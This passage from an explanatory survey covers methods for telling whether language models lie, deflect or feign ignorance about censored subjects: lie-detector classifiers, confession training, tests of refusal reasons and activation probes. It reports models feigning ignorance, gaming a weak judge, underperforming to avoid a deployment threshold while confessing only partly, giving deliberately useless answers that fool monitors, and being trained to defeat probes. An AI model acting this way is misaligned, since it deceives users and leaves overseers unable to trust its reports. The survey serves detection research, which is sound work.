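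A simple classifier then used the pattern of yes and no answers to estimate whether the earlier statement was a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained it on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to. For reasons the researchers did not fully understand, it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on false answers that flattered a user's opinion.

The method has done badly on more recent models with trained-in secrets. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. One type assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. This is feigned ignorance, since both the translation and the model's written reasoning show the knowledge.

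Cooney and colleagues retrained the unrelated-questions classifier for each model and measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. The median was 0.85 for ordinary models instructed to lie but 0.50, no better than guessing, for models trained to lie. Training may not fully explain the drop, because the classifier was also near chance when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide what it assumed about the user's gender. The classifier may have learned the signs of one kind of lie, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question, and missed denials of knowledge. Neither team tested political censorship, so a negative result from this method would not show that a censored model is answering honestly.

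### Grading the answer and admitting a falsehood

Casademunt and colleagues tested censored models on the same 90 questions they had used to measure what the models knew. They asked each model about its earlier answers in two ways. In the first, they showed the model the question and its answer, as if another model had written the answer, and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the second, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements.

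When the models graded their own answers presented as another model's, they were nearly as accurate as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking them directly whether they had answered untruthfully was less accurate. Qwen3-32B often admitted its untruthful answers, but it also tended to label more truthful answers untruthful than it did when grading them as another model's. Qwen3-VL-8B admitted to being untruthful more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

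The difference may come partly from how the questions were worded, and not only from whose answer the model thought it was grading. The grading question mentioned evasion, but the admission question did not. A model that had replied vaguely about social stability could truthfully say that it had stated nothing inaccurate, and the researchers would have counted that as a missed admission. A fairer comparison would use the same wording for both questions and change only the supposed author.

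The scores also leave out the hardest cases. Casademunt and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half the reference facts and contradicted none. They counted it as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half the facts. They excluded everything else, such as an answer that gave most of the facts but contradicted one. This makes every method look more accurate than it would on all the answers. Casademunt and colleagues report that the results did not change qualitatively under other definitions, including one that kept every answer.

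A model may grade an answer well without knowing the missing facts. For example, it may mark an official statement as biased only because it recognises the style. Models can also recognise some of their honest errors, so marking an answer as false isn't specific to evasion. Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers to trivia and science questions were true. The models' judgements had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 for scattered errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for stable ones. The grader should therefore also have to name the error and supply the correct fact, which the investigator can then check with a fresh, neutral question.

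Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar advantage for third-person questions across a wider range of lies. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, denials of ability and agreement with a mistaken user. Models of every size detected lies better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question is about itself. But part of the gap may come from the format, because the model could explain its reasoning before giving a score in the simplest third-person version, while it had to answer with a single letter in the simplest direct version.

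### Training models to detect lies or confess

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at reporting the kinds of lie it was trained on. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the lie types. The AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than simply asking. Training on one type of false claim of inability helped the models detect another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The models seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of lie. A detector trained on trivia lies may therefore miss a political deflection, which can consist entirely of true sentences.

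The labels were also uncertain. The researchers had first counted some probably random changes of answer as lies, and about 25% of the labels changed after GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a model may have no access to what caused its answer, in which case training on "Did you lie?" could not teach it to report that cause. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Anthropic researchers trained models to report behaviours learned in fine-tuning, and the technique also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

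OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and policies that its answer should have followed and reports whether the answer followed them. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

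Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. A model that has cheated on a programming test can point to the line of code where it did so, while a convincing denial takes more work. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded both answers and confessions using a weak judge that was poor at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with false word counts, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all such failures.

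Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage is based on all cases, including those where the model followed instructions. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI says that nearly all the misses came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. If that holds for factual questions, a confession-trained model should admit deflections more readily than honest errors, which would help an investigator tell them apart.

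Nobody has shown that confessions can reveal censorship, and I doubt they would do so reliably. A confession reports whether the answer followed the model's instructions and policies. If the developer's policy is to avoid a subject, a model that deflects has complied and may honestly report no violation. An investigator would have to ask specifically about omitted facts. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that models may confess only to what someone thinks to ask about.

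A confession can also be true but incomplete. In a test where scoring above a threshold would stop the model's deployment, the model sometimes confessed to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these confessions as borderline failures. The omitted reason is the important part for an investigator, because without it the confession establishes only that the answers were wrong.

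### What an admission proves

Models also apologise for correct answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so often enough to make its admissions misleading. When Cooney and colleagues built a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", they discarded cases in which the model had been honest but confessed anyway. An accusing question may make such false confessions more likely, since Hopkins and colleagues found that models adopted a user's mistaken opinion in a significant minority of cases.

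The value of an admission depends on how often the model makes one after a true answer. Suppose it admits an error after 80% of its false answers and 40% of its true ones. If half of its answers are false, the chance that an admission follows a false one is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

If only a fifth of the answers are false, the chance is 33%. For a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, which admits more often after truthful answers, an admission makes it slightly less likely that the answer was false. The investigator therefore has to ask the same neutrally worded follow-up question after answers already known to be true.

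Even a reliable admission would show only that the answer was false, since a model that guessed a birthday can also correctly admit that it was wrong. The investigator therefore needs to know how often the model admits errors on matched controls. An admission is much stronger evidence of deflection if it includes the fact the first answer avoided. If a model says it should have mentioned Liu's part in Charter 08, and gives the same fact in fresh conversations where nobody has hinted at it, it had the information. If it only apologises for any inaccuracy, it may be reacting to the follow-up question rather than to its earlier answer.

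## Testing the reasons a model gives for refusing

A refusal often includes a reason, which an investigator can check. Suppose a model declines to describe a banned protest and says it has no information about the event. If it does have information, it is feigning ignorance. But the claim may be true and not explain the refusal, because the model would have declined anyway. And when the stated reason is wrong, the model may have had no way of knowing the real one. An investigator therefore has to ask separately whether the reason is true, whether it caused the refusal, and whether the model could have known the cause.

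### The reasons models give

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into four groups: those that give no reason and those that cite inability, policy or ethics. Inability covers missing tools and knowledge. Policy refusals present the limit as a rule imposed on the model, while ethics refusals describe the request itself as harmful, improper or illegal.

Researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses. The models refused about 77% of the time. Of those refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

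Li and colleagues classified the reasons without testing whether they were true. Their percentages also come from requests for help with things like violent crime, where an ethical objection is usually plausible. A model can more easily claim ignorance about historical events, so the mix of reasons on censored subjects could be very different.

Each kind of reason needs its own check:

| Stated reason | Checking whether it is true | Removing the obstacle |
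|---|---|---|
| "I have no information about this event" | Ask for the same facts under neutral elicitation | Supply the information |
| "I can't access that record" | Inspect the model's tools and logs | Supply the record |
| "My guidelines don't allow political topics" | Read the instructions it received and the developer's published rules | Ask a version that the stated rule would allow |
| "This could put someone in danger" | Have people assess the danger | Keep the subject but take out the danger |

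A model's claims about its own policies are the hardest to disprove, because it may have learned a rule in training that appears in no document. Failing to find the rule therefore doesn't show that the model invented it. But if the model says it avoids all political topics and then discusses a Canadian election, the stated rule is wrong or incomplete.

### Removing the stated obstacle

To test whether a reason caused a refusal, an investigator can remove the stated obstacle and ask again. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, use a general form of this test. They have a model make a decision and name the factors behind it, then change one factor at a time and repeat the question:

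necessity score = trials in which the decision changes / valid trials

Suppose an investigator invents two protests, one in a Chinese city and one in a Canadian city, and asks a model about each 20 times. The model always replies that it has no information, which is true because neither protest happened. The investigator then adds a short news report on the protest to each question and asks the model to explain, using the report, why people were protesting. The model now answers 18 of the 20 questions about the Canadian protest but only 3 of the 20 about the Chinese one, so the necessity scores are 0.90 and 0.15.

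Lack of information therefore explains most of the refusals about Canada, but something else keeps the model from discussing the Chinese protest. In both cases, the model's original claim that it had no information was true, but the claim is false if the model repeats it after receiving the report.

Adding a report also makes the conversation longer, and the added length alone may weaken a deflection. Casademunt and colleagues found that even random chat made censored models more truthful. The investigator should therefore repeat the test with an unrelated report of the same length.

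A model's stated reason for refusing may be true even if the model still refuses once that obstacle is gone. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows why, using models that explain decisions made by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact was enough to disqualify the family, but Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets, it would be turned down again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems tested, when a request had two or more independent obstacles, removing any one of them was almost never enough to change the decision.

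Likewise, a model may both lack information about a protest and have learned to avoid the subject. The investigator can test for this by keeping the stated obstacle and removing the sensitive subject, as the Canadian question did before the report was added. The model declined that question too, so ignorance was enough to make it refuse. If it had made up an account of the Canadian protest instead, ignorance alone would not explain why it declined to discuss the Chinese one.

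Pawar and colleagues found that models' stated reasons are only a partial guide to their decisions. They tested eight models, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings. Each model rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that most influenced its rating. In 25.8% of responses, a factor the model left out changed the rating more often than the weakest factor it named. The models most often cited attempts to bypass their safeguards, although harmful requests had more effect on the ratings.

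### Claims of missing tools or access

Claims about tools are easier to check because developers write down what each tool can do. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that requests an account balance and receives the unreadable value "#Zx!!". If the model tells the user that the service returned an unreadable value, it is being honest. If it says it cannot access account balances, the reason is false, because the tool is described as providing them.

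An investigator needs both the tool's description and a record of what happened. The description shows whether the request was within the tool's scope. In 336 of Sethi and colleagues' 1,024 test cases, the request was outside that scope, so a model that cited this limit would have been right. The record shows whether the model called the tool and what the tool returned. A model that never called a working search tool has no basis for saying that the search failed.

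Sethi and colleagues made every tool call fail and studied the 688 cases that were within scope. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the tool's output, the model responded dishonestly 14.1% of the time, nearly always by presenting an invented or unusable value as the answer. About one of the 688 responses gave a false reason for declining, compared with about 12 without that instruction.

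This model therefore rarely gave false excuses on ordinary subjects such as stock levels and flight times. An investigator could test for evasion by asking a model to use the same working search tool to find news about a censored protest and about a football match. If the model repeatedly claims that it can't search, but only for the protest, a general misunderstanding of the tool probably isn't the cause.

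### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers have put a known cause of a model's answer in the prompt and shown that the model's explanation can leave it out. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates depend partly on the grader, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases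 gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model can also mention a cause in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) studied 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Some of this gap may come from length, because the reasoning often ran to thousands of tokens and so had more chances to include a keyword. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can also appear for reasons unrelated to the hint.

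Young suggests that the omissions are a side effect of training rather than intentional deception. If training rewards only the final answer, a model may learn to leave suspicious-looking details out of that answer while still using them in its reasoning. These experiments do not measure how often models misstate their reasons for refusing. A model can point to a hint because it is a sentence in the prompt, but a trained tendency to avoid a subject may have no counterpart there.

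### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its answers

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers on topics censored in China. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles the authorities had suppressed. For 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

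Finding no such cases among the 20 controls is weak evidence, because a sample of that size would contain none about 9% of the time even if the true rate were 11%. But answers on sensitive topics also kept significantly fewer of the keywords overall. The keywords came from the questions, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that the model was addressing the topic. To show that it was withholding information, an investigator would have to find a correct fact that was in the reasoning but in neither the question nor the answer.

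Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, so they also could not tell whether the model itself dropped the material or a filter removed it between the reasoning and the answer.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1's censored responses typically contained no written reasoning. In 97.3% of cases R1 gave a formulaic answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused. A typical refusal said that R1 was an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Since the other models did not flag the questions as unsafe, this looks more like a stock phrase than an assessment of the question.

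If a response has no reasoning, there is nothing to compare with its answer. The missing reasoning is a warning sign, but it doesn't seem to cause the refusal by itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. The model stopped reasoning immediately when it refused a question, but when the researchers forced it to stop this way on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

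### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Some models avoid a request by appearing to comply. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with material that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise useless. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within one family of models, and more capable models produced more convincing false answers. Every tested monitor that relied only on the text misclassified these answers as real compliance.

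Deflection can look like honest error when the model gives a wrong answer and no reason for refusing. There is then no stated obstacle to remove, and a reader may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. A single wrong answer cannot rule that out, so the evidence has to come from matched controls or from the model's activations, which Panfilov and colleagues found could reliably reveal this behaviour.

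### Whether the model could know its reason

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's refusal is determined before the specific grounds for it. The study compared questions that models refused because they lacked the answer with questions they refused on safety grounds. Both kinds of refusal shifted the models' activations in similar directions, most strongly between a quarter and halfway through the series of layers that process the text. Features specific to ignorance or safety appeared mainly in later layers.

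The same refusal can also come with different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model's activations in 11 directions associated with refusal, using prompts the model already refused. The most common kind of explanation changed with the direction. This doesn't show that the reasons models usually give are false.

Written reasoning may not reveal the cause either. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in one small model trained on a larger model's outputs, the opening sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the model would refuse, and openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. The later arguments therefore had little effect on the outcome, however sensible they sounded. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also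 warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision, so an investigator should first record whether the model refuses without being asked why.

Some evidence also suggests that models have some insight into their own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how 18 models would answer 7,000 questions, each a slight variation on one the 18 models had already answered. Seeing a model's explanation of its earlier answer reduced the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger.

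But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved into the men. On the income and cancer questions, however, misleading explanations mostly involved factors such as education and occupation rather than protected characteristics such as sex or race. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had trouble putting their reasoning into words rather than that they were hiding social bias.

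An investigator could use the same method on refusals. If a model says it declined a question about Tiananmen because it avoids discussing violence, a predictor would expect it to decline a similar question about Kent State and to answer a question about a peaceful vigil for the Tiananmen victims. If the model does the opposite, its explanation is misleading, but that still would not show that the model knew the real cause.

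A false reason may also be a stock phrase. A model with a working clock tool may say it can't tell the time because many chatbots can't. If it makes similar false claims about clocks, files and weather reports, a general habit is enough to explain a false claim about a protest. If the false claims appear mainly on sensitive subjects where the model can do what was asked, they are better evidence of evasive confabulation, though not of any intent to hide something.

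## Reading from internal states whether the model has the answer

Neutral elicitation cannot detect evasion if a model deflects every version of a question. But researchers who can run the model themselves can check whether its activations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones when it answers incorrectly.

### The Concealed Information Test

Police have a similar problem with suspects who deny knowing anything about a crime. In 1959 the psychologist David Lykken published a test for knowledge rather than lying. The examiner asks multiple-choice questions about details that only someone involved would know, and measures a physical response, such as sweating, to each option. *It's a match!?*, a paper on choosing the options, gives the example of a bank robber who escaped by car. The examiner asks whether the robber fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. The robber should react more to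 "car" than to the other options, but an innocent person has no reason to.

An innocent person will still sometimes react most to the right option by chance. With five options this happens on one question in five, so the chance of it happening on five questions in a row is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125 ≈ 0.03%

Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, reports that Lykken's test identified 88% of people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly flagged none of the others. In two studies of Israeli criminal cases, it wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones, perhaps because the examiners asked only two or so questions per case.

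A clear result shows only that the suspect knows the details of the crime, not how they learned them, and an innocent person who has read them in a newspaper will recognise them too. A guilty suspect can also mask their reaction to the right option by biting their tongue when the examiner reads out the wrong ones.

### Scoring each answer option

Dingeto adapted the test to language models, measuring activations instead of sweat. The investigator gives the model a question with its answer options and records the activations in one middle layer at the end of each option. The activations for each option form a long list of numbers, x.

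The investigator does this first for questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to hide the answer. For each question, they subtract the average of the wrong options' numbers from the right option's numbers. Averaging the results over all the questions gives a *recognition direction*:

w = average over known questions of (x_correct − average x of the wrong options)

The subtraction cancels whatever the options have in common, such as the subject of the question. On a new question, the investigator scores each option j by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in w and adding up the products:

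r_j = x_j · w

The option with the highest score is the one the model appears to recognise as correct. The last step compares this score with the score of the option the model gave:

D = highest r_j − r_given

D is zero when the model gives the option it recognises. It is large when the model clearly recognises one option but gives another.

Suppose two models both say that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2008, when the right answer is 2010. Their scores, invented for this example, are:

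| | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |

Model A recognises 2010 but says 2008. No option stands out for Model B, which suggests that it is guessing.

The test needs more than two options, because with only two, a probe can find the hidden answer by detecting which option the model is about to give and picking the other. One of Dingeto's probes reached 98.5% accuracy this way, but fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on hidden ones. The recognition direction stayed above chance in the same check.

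Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that picked out Gemma-2-9B's hidden answers 82% of the time. A direction fitted on one set of exam questions worked almost as well on others. This could be useful for censored subjects, because an investigator could fit the direction on questions about Kent State and apply it to questions about Tiananmen, without first getting the model to answer a sensitive question honestly. If the official account scored highest instead of the true one, the model might have learned a false account. Dingeto tested the method on exam and trivia questions, but not on political ones.

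### Hidden, unknown and removed answers

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The recognition scores could be used to identify the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. When the models did not know the answer, accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

The method also worked on models trained to hide answers. It recovered 85% of the hidden answers from a Gemma model that Dingeto had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, but only 63% from a version trained to imitate a weaker model. Other researchers had built two more of the models. The method recovered 93% of the hidden answers from one that answered correctly only when given a password, and 90% from one with "circuit breakers", a form of training meant to interrupt harmful answers.

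Finding the right option is easier than deciding whether the model knew the right answer when it gave a particular wrong one. Dingeto used D for this harder task, separating wrong answers to known questions from answers to unknown ones. A question counted as known only if the model passed the strict rotation check. The table gives the AUROC for D, for a detector that used only the model's output and its probabilities, and for the two combined.

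| How the model hides answers | Activations (D) | Output only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly without a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | – |
| Answers wrongly without a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.72 is too low to settle a single case. The activations also added little for the last two models, because these models' low confidence already showed which answers were wrong. Activations are more useful when a model is confidently wrong, as a censored model would be if it recited an approved account with full confidence. In a separate comparison of hidden and honest answers, the output-only AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's confidence in its false answers rose, while the AUROC for activations stayed near 0.95.

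Dingeto also tested the effects of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Gemma-2-9B recognised the right answers to a set of questions about hazardous science 85% of the time before unlearning and 39% afterwards, about the same as for questions whose answers it had never known. When Dingeto tried to remove only the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell to 34%. Recognition in biology also fell, from 91% to 68%, so the unlearning was not very precise.

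The safest conclusion from these results is that the model no longer recognises the answer when it reads it. They don't show that the knowledge has gone from the model's weights. The unlearning method that Dingeto used on Gemma disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted material, which are what the recognition scores measure. Another method, which trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers, also reduced recognition to about the unknown level in a Qwen model, but only partly in a second model. Other researchers have found that a little further training can bring back some unlearned knowledge.

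Finally, Dingeto tested whether the model uses the recognition direction or the direction merely accompanies knowledge. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time. Random directions did so 0.5% of the time, and a direction that only promotes the option's letter never did. The effect was smaller in Microsoft's Phi-4, at 12.2%. This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer, but most attempts failed, and a test that removed the direction did not show that the model needs it.

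### Where recognition scores fail

The method needs a list of candidate answers that includes the right one. For open questions, Dingeto built the list by sampling the model's own answers with and without the pressure to hide them. With these lists, the method distinguished hidden from unknown answers on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.78. It identified the hidden answer 74% of the time, but a method using only the text did so 68% of the time, so the activations contributed little to finding the answer itself. The method also fails if none of a censored model's samples contain the true answer, unless the investigator adds it to the list.

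D also requires a copy of the model from before it was trained to hide answers, because Dingeto fitted the direction on that copy. An auditor checking a published model for tampering will have this copy, but an outsider studying a censored chat model may not, and would then have to fit the direction on the censored model's answers to harmless questions.

A low score has the same meaning whether a developer removed the knowledge or the model never had it.

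A developer can also train a model to defeat the test. Dingeto trained a model to hide its answers while keeping its recognition scores flat. The model still answered 71% of questions correctly when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 34%, compared with 31% for unknown questions, and more powerful probes did no better. Dingeto had previously reported that a fixed direction could withstand this attack, but retracted the claim because the earlier test had used the same questions for fitting and testing.

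That model was still detectable because it scored too low. Without the trigger, it got 11% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 25%. If a model guessed at random on 100 four-option questions, it would score 11 or lower only about once in 2,500 tries, so this model must have been using some information about which option to avoid. Ben-Shakhar describes a similar test for people, which relies on the difficulty of guessing randomly when you know the answer. A score far below chance doesn't prove that a model is hiding the answer, since a model with a common misconception would also keep choosing the wrong option. But this model had shown that it knew the answers.

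### True and false denials in the same words

Recognition scores work when a model gives a wrong answer, but a model that feigns ignorance gives no answer. Kretschmar and colleagues included false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models with downloadable weights. In one of its seven sets, a model sees a hazardous question, for example about biological weapons, and has to say only whether it knows the answer. The reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing an answer it has been shown to know. These models presumably deny knowledge because of their safety training, so the denials resemble a censored model's claim to have no information.

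Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that the full set can make a useless detector look good. Llama-3.3-70B produced 139 lies in this set, and 125 of them were denials. Only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers were. A detector that merely checks whether the reply denies knowledge would therefore have an AUROC of

0.5 + (125/139 − 135/2,000)/2 ≈ 0.92

without any information about what the model knows. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues looked separately at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave 78 of these falsely and 112 truthfully.

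Al Zami and colleagues first tried *role-play directions*. To make one, researchers have a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, then subtract the average activations of the honest characters from those of the deceptive ones. The team took a published set of roles and added ten. Four of the new characters denied things they knew, three did not know the answer and said so, and three knew the answer and gave it.

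A direction built from the ten new roles had an AUROC of 0.92 on the full set. It flagged 88% of the lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer, so it was detecting denials, whether true or false. This is probably because all four deceptive characters denied knowledge while only half of the honest ones did, so subtracting one group from the other partly captured the difference between saying "I don't know" and giving an answer.

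On identically worded denials, the best role-play direction scored 0.72 for Llama. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions, and the top 2.5% reached 0.73 or more, so 0.72 is not clearly better than chance.

They then built a *knowledge direction*. Claude wrote 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 questions about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. The researchers put the same denial after every question, as if the model had written it, and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The table shows how well this direction separated false denials from true ones with the same wording. A score above the value in the last column beats 97.5% of random directions.

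| Model | Knowledge direction | Best role-play direction | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The knowledge direction clearly passed on Llama and Mistral and barely passed on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, but that result is inconclusive because the comparison included only 34 lies.

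Even the good results don't prove that the direction measures knowledge. The true and false denials followed different questions, so the direction could be picking up a difference in subject matter. A simple text classifier could also distinguish between the answerable and unanswerable questions used to build the direction 95% of the time. A second direction built from more closely matched questions gave nearly the same results, which makes a simple difference in wording a less likely explanation. A stronger test would ask the same question of two versions of a model, one that knows the answer and one that doesn't.

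Al Zami and colleagues ran a related test on models that other researchers had trained to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. The knowledge direction scored 0.86 on the Llama version, just above the 0.82 needed, but only 0.44 on the Mistral version. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of honest answers, it caught 21% of Llama's lies, averaged over five of the Liars' Bench sets. For now, a high score is a reason to question a denial further, but a low score is little evidence that the denial is honest.

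### Familiar names and honest guesses

Research on honest error has found signals in activations that help explain why models guess. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder* to study how Google's Gemma 2 models process names. This tool breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only for names the model knew facts about, such as LeBron James. Others were active for unfamiliar names, such as Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. The same features separated known from unfamiliar names for players, films, songs and cities.

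Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features while the smaller model answered questions. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made it decline nearly every question. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The unfamiliar-name feature also reduced how much later parts of the model attended to the name, which they must do to retrieve facts about it. The researchers found these features in a version of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal when deciding whether to decline.

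*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress this default. If these features become active for a name the model recognises but knows little about, it makes up an answer, and this kind of hallucination is an honest error.

Other models have the signal but don't act on it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked four models in Polish about real and invented people and places. Before the models began to answer, probes of their activations distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling accounts for some of this, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. Gemma-4-12B often declined to answer, but the other three never did in 1,600 answers each.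 One of them, Qwen3-14B, gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real people and places and made up answers about the rest.

If Qwen3 never admits ignorance about obscure Polish writers, it would be odd for it to say it has no information about a banned protest. An investigator would need to check this with matched controls about the same type of subject. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about cities, which looks like general caution about biographies. An investigator who compared its answers about dissidents with its answers about cities could mistake this caution for censorship.

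Brzezinka could also control how often Gemma-4-12B declined to answer. Steering its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering them towards "familiar" cut the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) got a similar result with Llama-3-8B in *Where Confabulation Lives*. By default, the model listed symptoms of an invented illness, "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", but after they steered its activations, it said that the illness appeared to be fictional. Moderate steering left its answers about real things mostly unchanged.

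A probe of a model's activations can detect unanswerable questions far more reliably than the model declines them. One probe of Llama-3.1-8B told answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones. Its refusals therefore had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. Many of the unanswerable questions asked for opinions or predictions, and the probe may have recognised that type of question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Still, a model can clearly make up an answer while its activations mark the question as unanswerable. This doesn't show that the answer is evasive, because ordinary guessing can produce the same combination.

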